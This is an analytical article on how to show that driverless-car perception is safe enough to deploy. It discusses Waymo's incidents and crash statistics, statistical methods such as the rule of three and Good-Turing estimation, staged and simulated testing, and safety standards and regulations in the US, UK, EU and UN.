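The defence is stronger if it refers to arrangements of objects. A detector may have been trained on thousands of cones and fire engines, but never on a fire engine parked across two lanes while an officer waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road. Almost every emergency scene is a unique arrangement. But this defence is less reassuring for developers, because it implies that correcting errors in one arrangement may do little for the next. That would also explain why Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the company had studied 13 incursions.

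NHTSA's argument has a gap too. Published accounts of the letter describe several kinds of incident but give no rate, and a fleet that makes two million trips a month will produce a visible pattern of failures even if it handles most emergency scenes well. The relevant figure is the number of failures per emergency scene encountered. If the cars in the example blocked responders once a week, they would fail at 2% of emergency scenes but on only one trip in 500,000. The rate per trip would make the problem look negligible, even though firefighters would encounter it regularly.

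Despite the pattern, on 30 July the agency allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. The same day, it opened a consultation on federal guidance that includes how driverless cars should behave around emergency responders.

### What Waymo said about the incidents

Waymo's main reply in the roadworks cases is that nobody was hurt. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports no injuries in the 13 spring incursions, and Waymo said the 11 in autumn caused no collisions or injuries. The company told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). It also says its overall injury record is much better than that of human drivers.

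The absence of injuries does limit how dangerous a typical incursion can have been. If each one had a 10% chance of injuring someone, the chance that all 24 would pass without an injury is

0.9²⁴ = 8%,

so a risk that high is unlikely. With a 5% chance per incursion, the result would be 29%, which is not surprising at all. A 5% risk of injury each time a car enters roadworks would still be unacceptable, particularly to the people who work there. The 24 incursions are also less informative than 24 separate tests, because at least 15 of them took place on just three days, and several cars may have driven through the same closure.

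According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, Waymo called its handling of the flood "an area of improvement" and said it was adding software safeguards and limiting access to areas at risk of flash floods. On school buses, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said Waymo would continue to analyse its cars' performance and make the necessary fixes. That is a reasonable commitment for a company whose software changes every few weeks, but it means the public learns whether a fix has worked mainly from how the cars behave afterwards.

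## What would show that perception is ready for deployment

Waymo says it evaluates every software release before deployment, yet one release made its cars drive past stopped school buses. Better evidence could come from miles driven, from an estimate of how much of the long tail of rare cases a system has yet to encounter, or from staged tests. A developer can also combine these in a written safety argument.

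### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of a fatal failure in every mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of no failure in *n* miles is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to *e*^(−*pn*). The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

*e*^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 = 3.0 and *p* = 3 ÷ *n*.

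Under the rule of three, a developer whose cars have driven *n* miles without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 3 ÷ *n* per mile.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared this limit with the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The number of miles required without a death is

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 = 275 million.

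Even if nobody died, a hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. To measure a rate of 1.09 to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By its figures, there are about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths. This correction raises the required driving distance to about 300 million miles, which strengthens RAND's conclusion.

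Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure. But the company does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calls this assumption "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

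Waymo's software has changed many times over those miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June. At that pace, an unchanged version would need more than 16 months to reach 275 million miles. Miles driven by earlier versions are good evidence about a new version only if the new version is at least as safe, which is what the developer is trying to establish.

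### Waymo's record against human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates between driverless cars and human drivers takes fewer miles. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its driverless cars, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. It calculates the human rate from police reports and traffic estimates for the areas where it operates, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It leaves out freeways and adjusts the human rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

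| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

The totals in the first row are calculated from Waymo's rates and mileage. Waymo shows its own 95% intervals in charts. Those in the table are calculated from the crash counts, assuming that crashes occur at random (a Poisson distribution) and that the human rate is exact. A fleet with a true average of 14 pedestrian crashes over this distance could have only seven by luck, but a fleet with an average of 93 could not.

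The comparison with human drivers depends on which crashes and drivers the human rate includes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Goodall (2021) points out that average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that matches the average is "somewhere between drunk and sober". If removing those drivers halved the unadjusted human rate to 1.28, Waymo's would still be 48% lower.

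Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new robotaxis with a human fleet that includes old cars mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), partly addresses this criticism by also comparing Waymo with recent human-driven cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than human-driven cars overall. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

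Waymo's cars also often drive empty, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes can lower the injury rate because fewer people are at risk. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle also fell by 82%. The weakest result is for rear-end crashes, where crashes with injuries fell by only 48%. Waymo's table does not separate the crashes in which its car was hit, so it cannot show whether sudden braking contributed.

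IIHS, an institute funded by insurers, has provided the main independent check. Its study, *Rise of the machines*, found the 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes mentioned earlier. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Because the data included only 64 Waymo crashes, the interval for the reduction is wide, at about 60% to 76%. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', according to Clubic, but Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the sample there was small.

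IIHS researchers had to read crash descriptions one by one to judge which crashes were serious enough for a police report, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers.

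*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats comparisons per mile as stronger evidence than raw incident counts, but only when the roads and operating conditions are similar. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it does not cover the incidents in 2026 when its cars entered closed freeway lanes. It also does not count cases where a car passes a school bus without injuring anyone. Infobae reports that Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such summaries can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

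### Wheelchair users in the crash record

A 93% reduction in injury crashes across all pedestrians gives very little information about a rare group of them. Suppose one in 200 of the pedestrian injury crashes expected from human drivers involves a wheelchair user. Human drivers would then be expected to have 93 ÷ 200, or about 0.47, such crashes over Waymo's whole mileage.

Even if none of Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes involved a wheelchair user, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 3 such crashes over the same distance, more than six times the 0.47 expected of human drivers. The record would therefore be consistent with both a system that never injures wheelchair users and one that is several times as dangerous to them as human drivers are.

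At this share, Waymo would need about 1.7 billion miles without such a crash to show that its cars are no worse than human drivers for wheelchair users, and far more for unicyclists. Crash statistics can show that perception works well enough for common road users, but for rarer ones a developer needs measurements that do not depend on someone being hurt.

### How much of the long tail remains unseen

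In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares training data with lottery tickets. A sample of a million Powerball tickets would probably not include the top prize, the most important outcome. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important. He argues that driving has a "heavy tail", meaning that there are so many different rare situations that their combined risk stays significant even after a developer has dealt with many of them.

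One definition of an edge case is something missing or rare in the training data, however common it is on the road. By this definition, winter coats are an edge case for a system trained only in summer. New combinations of familiar things are also edge cases. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks similar to a construction worker holding a portable one, but the car may pass the fixed sign once the way is clear, while it has to wait at the worker's sign.

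Koopman says that any error without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition. A claim that is true by definition can't be tested, and this one can lead engineers to make the wrong repair. For example, Waymo's car in San Antonio detected flood water that might be too deep and drove in anyway, so it needed a rule for stopping more than it needed training images of floods.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the shape of the tail matters less than the rarity of dangerous events. Training changes a network's settings in small steps, each calculated from a batch of examples. Suppose only one scene in a million is relevant to a certain danger. The other scenes push the settings in random directions, which cancel out over the whole dataset but not within a single batch. Liu and Feng prove that, under certain assumptions, the variance of each step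 is then at least a million times as high as it would be if only the relevant scenes counted. Averaging out that noise would take a million times as many scenes.

The proof assumes that ordinary scenes contribute nothing useful on average. This seems too pessimistic for perception, since pictures of ordinary cyclists help a detector recognise a unicyclist. But the paper's comparison of scale is worrying. Methods that correct for unequal numbers of examples usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical events in driving can be rarer than one in a million. Better systems also produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) add that crashes alone are not enough, because the software also has to learn from near misses in which it did the right thing.

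A developer can estimate how often its cars will meet something entirely new with a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during wartime codebreaking. Suppose engineers sort a million encounters into kinds of object and find 200 kinds that occurred exactly once. If they remove one encounter at random, its kind will be missing from the other 999,999 only if it is one of those 200. The chance of that is

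200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 5,000,

which is also the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. A car with 1,000 encounters an hour would meet a new kind about every five hours.

The estimate can also test Koopman's argument. Suppose the fleet records another million encounters. If it has nearly run out of new kinds, the number of kinds seen exactly once might fall to 50, and the chance that the next encounter is a new kind would be 50 in two million, or 1 in 40,000. With a heavy tail, the number might rise to 350, making the chance about 1 in 5,700, so the fleet would still meet new kinds almost as often as before, after driving twice as far.

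The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide road users and objects into kinds, and on who sorts them. If the engineers rely on the detector's own labels, the estimate will be too low, because a unicyclist labelled as a cyclist adds nothing to the count. People would have to check at least a random sample of the recordings.

The method also assumes that future encounters will resemble past ones, as if the car drew them all from the same population. Moving to a new city breaks this assumption. Suppose 50 of the 200 kinds seen once were unusual scooters and skateboards, recorded in a suburb. As mentioned earlier, Waymo's cars met scooter and skateboard riders eight to nine times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in suburban Chandler. If such encounters become 8.5 times as frequent and everything else stays the same, the chance of a new kind rises to

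(150 + 50 × 8.5) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0575%,

or 1 in 1,740. Even this counts only changes in frequency. The new city may also have things that do not exist in the old one, and the old recordings cannot show how many. Koopman's examples of local knowledge include the chairs that people in some neighbourhoods use to reserve parking spaces. A developer could recalculate the estimate from supervised driving in each new city before removing the driver.

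### Staged and simulated encounters

A developer can stage encounters with rare road users on a closed course instead of waiting for them to happen. For example, it can send a wheelchair user, or a dummy in a wheelchair, across the road at night from behind a parked van. It can then repeat the test at different speeds and measure when the system first detects the person or dummy.

Such tests are especially good at exposing faults. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks. A detector with that fault could still have a high average precision for pedestrians, but a few pictures of people in yellow jackets would reveal the fault.

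By the rule of three, a developer that wants to show with 95% confidence that its system misses fewer than one wheelchair user in 1,000 needs about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. A test team could send the same wheelchair past the car 3,000 times within weeks, but these encounters would not be independent, because a detector that recognises the wheelchair once will probably do so again. The result would mostly be evidence about that one wheelchair, so the team should vary the chairs, users, clothing and loads before it adds repetitions.

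Simulation makes variation cheap and can also produce dangerous events far more often than they occur on the road. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in a million street crossings, and the simulator makes this happen once in 100. Out of 10,000 simulated crossings, about 100 include a child, and the car hits the child in five. The estimated rate on real roads is

(5 ÷ 10,000) × (1 in a million ÷ 1 in 100) = 5 in 100 million crossings.

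This technique, called importance sampling, needs a reliable figure for how often the event happens in reality. Liu and Feng also warn that it becomes very inefficient for complex scenes with many road users, so existing tests usually cover short scenes with few moving objects. Importance sampling also cannot reveal an object that nobody thought to put in the simulator.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler and simulated its own software in their place. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is limited evidence of driving skill, because obeying the speed limit and driving sober would be enough to avoid many of those conflicts. The reconstructions also start from the vehicles' paths and speeds, not the sensor readings a robotaxi would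 have received, so they are better evidence about driving decisions than about perception.

The more realistic a test's sensor data are, the better its results predict performance on the road. PEBAL, one of the obstacle-detection methods described earlier, did far better on objects pasted into images than on photographs of real ones. The two tests also differed in their roads, but a developer that had used only the pasted objects would have badly overestimated how well PEBAL detects real obstacles.

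A company can check whether its staged tests are too easy by restaging encounters its cars have had in traffic. If the system detects wheelchair users at 60 metres on the closed course but at only 45 metres in similar conditions on the road, the staged tests are too easy, at least for that group. This check requires some real encounters with each group, but far fewer than a test based on crashes would.

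### Arguing from known hazards to unknown ones

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken. For example, a lidar that works perfectly can still return too few points from a chain. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The examples in the table come from earlier sections, except the one in the bottom left.

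| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An ordinary cyclist whom the car detects in time | Chains, after the first collisions |
| Unknown | A strange vehicle that the car would avoid anyway | A pickup towed at an angle, before December 2023 |

The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it drives. It also has to search for unknown scenarios until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Finding a hazard does not remove it. For example, Waymo's cars kept hitting chains long after the company identified the problem.

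A developer could estimate the unknown hazardous part by combining the Good-Turing estimate with a test of how the system handles new things. Suppose engineers review the 200 objects whose kinds appeared only once, none of which the software had learned from before, and find that it responded dangerously to 10 of them. The estimated rate of hazardous encounters with new kinds is then

1 in 5,000 × 10 ÷ 200 = 1 in 100,000 encounters.

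At 1,000 encounters an hour, that is one every 100 hours of driving. Most would cause no crash, but a fleet of 4,000 cars would have hundreds a day. The standard sets no universal limit for this rate, so the developer has to choose and justify one.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, requires a developer to write a safety case. This divides the claim that the car is acceptably safe into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim that the car will not hit wheelchair users at junctions might be divided into claims that the system detects them early enough, tracks them when a van hides them and predicts their speed correctly. The developer also has to show that the perception system's classes cover what the car will meet in its operational design domain, but the standard does not set a pass mark for detection.

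This approach exposes gaps in the evidence. An assessor can object if the only evidence for the claim about wheelchair users is a high score for all pedestrians. But a developer can still write a persuasive argument around an untested assumption, so the approach's reliability depends largely on whether the assessor is independent and sees the underlying data.

Waymo describes a similar process. Its safety case is meant to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo checks each software release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and operation. One test compares the software with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the road, which is a higher standard than the average driver. But Waymo's public summary does not give the acceptance criteria for perception, such as how early the system must detect a wheelchair user. Software with the school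 bus fault also passed this process, so at least one important claim in the safety case was wrong or missing.

A safety case for a robotaxi has to include its remote assistants. Koopman argues that current robotaxis are not viable for general use without them. For remote assistance to work, the car has to recognise that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene and have enough time to act. The assistant also has to make the right decision, since the car may have no way to detect a mistake. Recognising that the car needs help is the hardest requirement for perception to meet, because a detector can give an unfamiliar object a high confidence score.

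Companies have sometimes recognised before an accident that they needed better ways to measure safety. RAND says Uber's self-driving division asked it for a framework to do this in the summer of 2017, less than a year before the crash in Tempe.

### What the rules required by late 2026

No federal rule in the United States required a driverless car's perception system to pass a test before the car entered service. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment and crash protection. The delayed rule on automatic emergency braking would add tests with vehicles and pedestrian dummies, but not with unusual objects. NHTSA mainly acts after cars are in service, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. States can add conditions, but California also acted after incidents on the road when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving.

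The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers in Goodall's average. But the act itself does not set detection rates for particular road users, and the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

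In 2022, the European Union adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer must show that the system detects and responds to relevant objects and events in its operational design domain, and authorities check the manufacturer's safety management and carry out tests. The rules include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph, to demonstrate this from driving data alone, so in practice it has to rely on other evidence.

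United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, sets unusually specific requirements for perception. The version adopted in 2020, for speeds up to 60 km/h, required a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. It also required the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. That is walking pace, so the test doesn't cover a scooter rider crossing at 18 km/h. That omission is more defensible on the roads the rule covers, where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, than it would be in a city.

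In January 2026, a UN working group approved a draft regulation covering automated driving more generally and sent it to its parent body for a vote that June. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring after deployment. It is closer to UL 4600 than to Regulation 157. This approach suits systems that drive in many different places, but it makes the assessor more responsible for asking about rare road users.

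### Safer on average, with odd failures

The first argument for deploying a system that is safer on average is that waiting would lead to more injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. At the recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, a three-month pause would lead to about 155 more injury crashes if human drivers covered those miles instead. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) suggests that accepting smaller risks in the short term may bring larger gains later, as the cars learn from experience.

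On this view, the strangeness of an error should not count against the system. A person hit by a distracted driver is no better off because the mistake is familiar. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. Demanding that a robotaxi handle every odd object would also hold it to a standard that no human driver meets.

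The case against is strongest where the errors fall on a particular group. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 pedestrians over some distance, five of them wheelchair users. A new system injures 70 of the other pedestrians but twice as many wheelchair users:

70 + 10 = 80 injuries, a reduction of 92%.

If it had protected wheelchair users as well as everyone else, the reduction would have been 93%. The average hardly changes, yet wheelchair users face double the danger. They did not choose that risk and may be unable to use the robotaxis that create it, while the company earns the fares and its passengers get the convenience. Human drivers also impose risks on people who did not agree to them, but a company could discover this unequal risk in advance and decide to accept it.

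Koopman warns that additional training may not correct an unusual error, and the repeated failures at school buses and closed lanes support him. This weakens the argument that cars learn from experience. If a fix works only for the last incident, it does not protect the people who encounter the next unusual failure.

Both sides have a point, but they disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Waymo's record on city streets is strong enough that removing its cars because of a few odd failures would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. Putting the same software on freeways or in a very different city would still require new evidence, and a company with a good overall record should still check whether its cars are more dangerous to a particular group. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week probably meets many wheelchair users, and its operator could publish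 how far away the cars were when they began to track each one.
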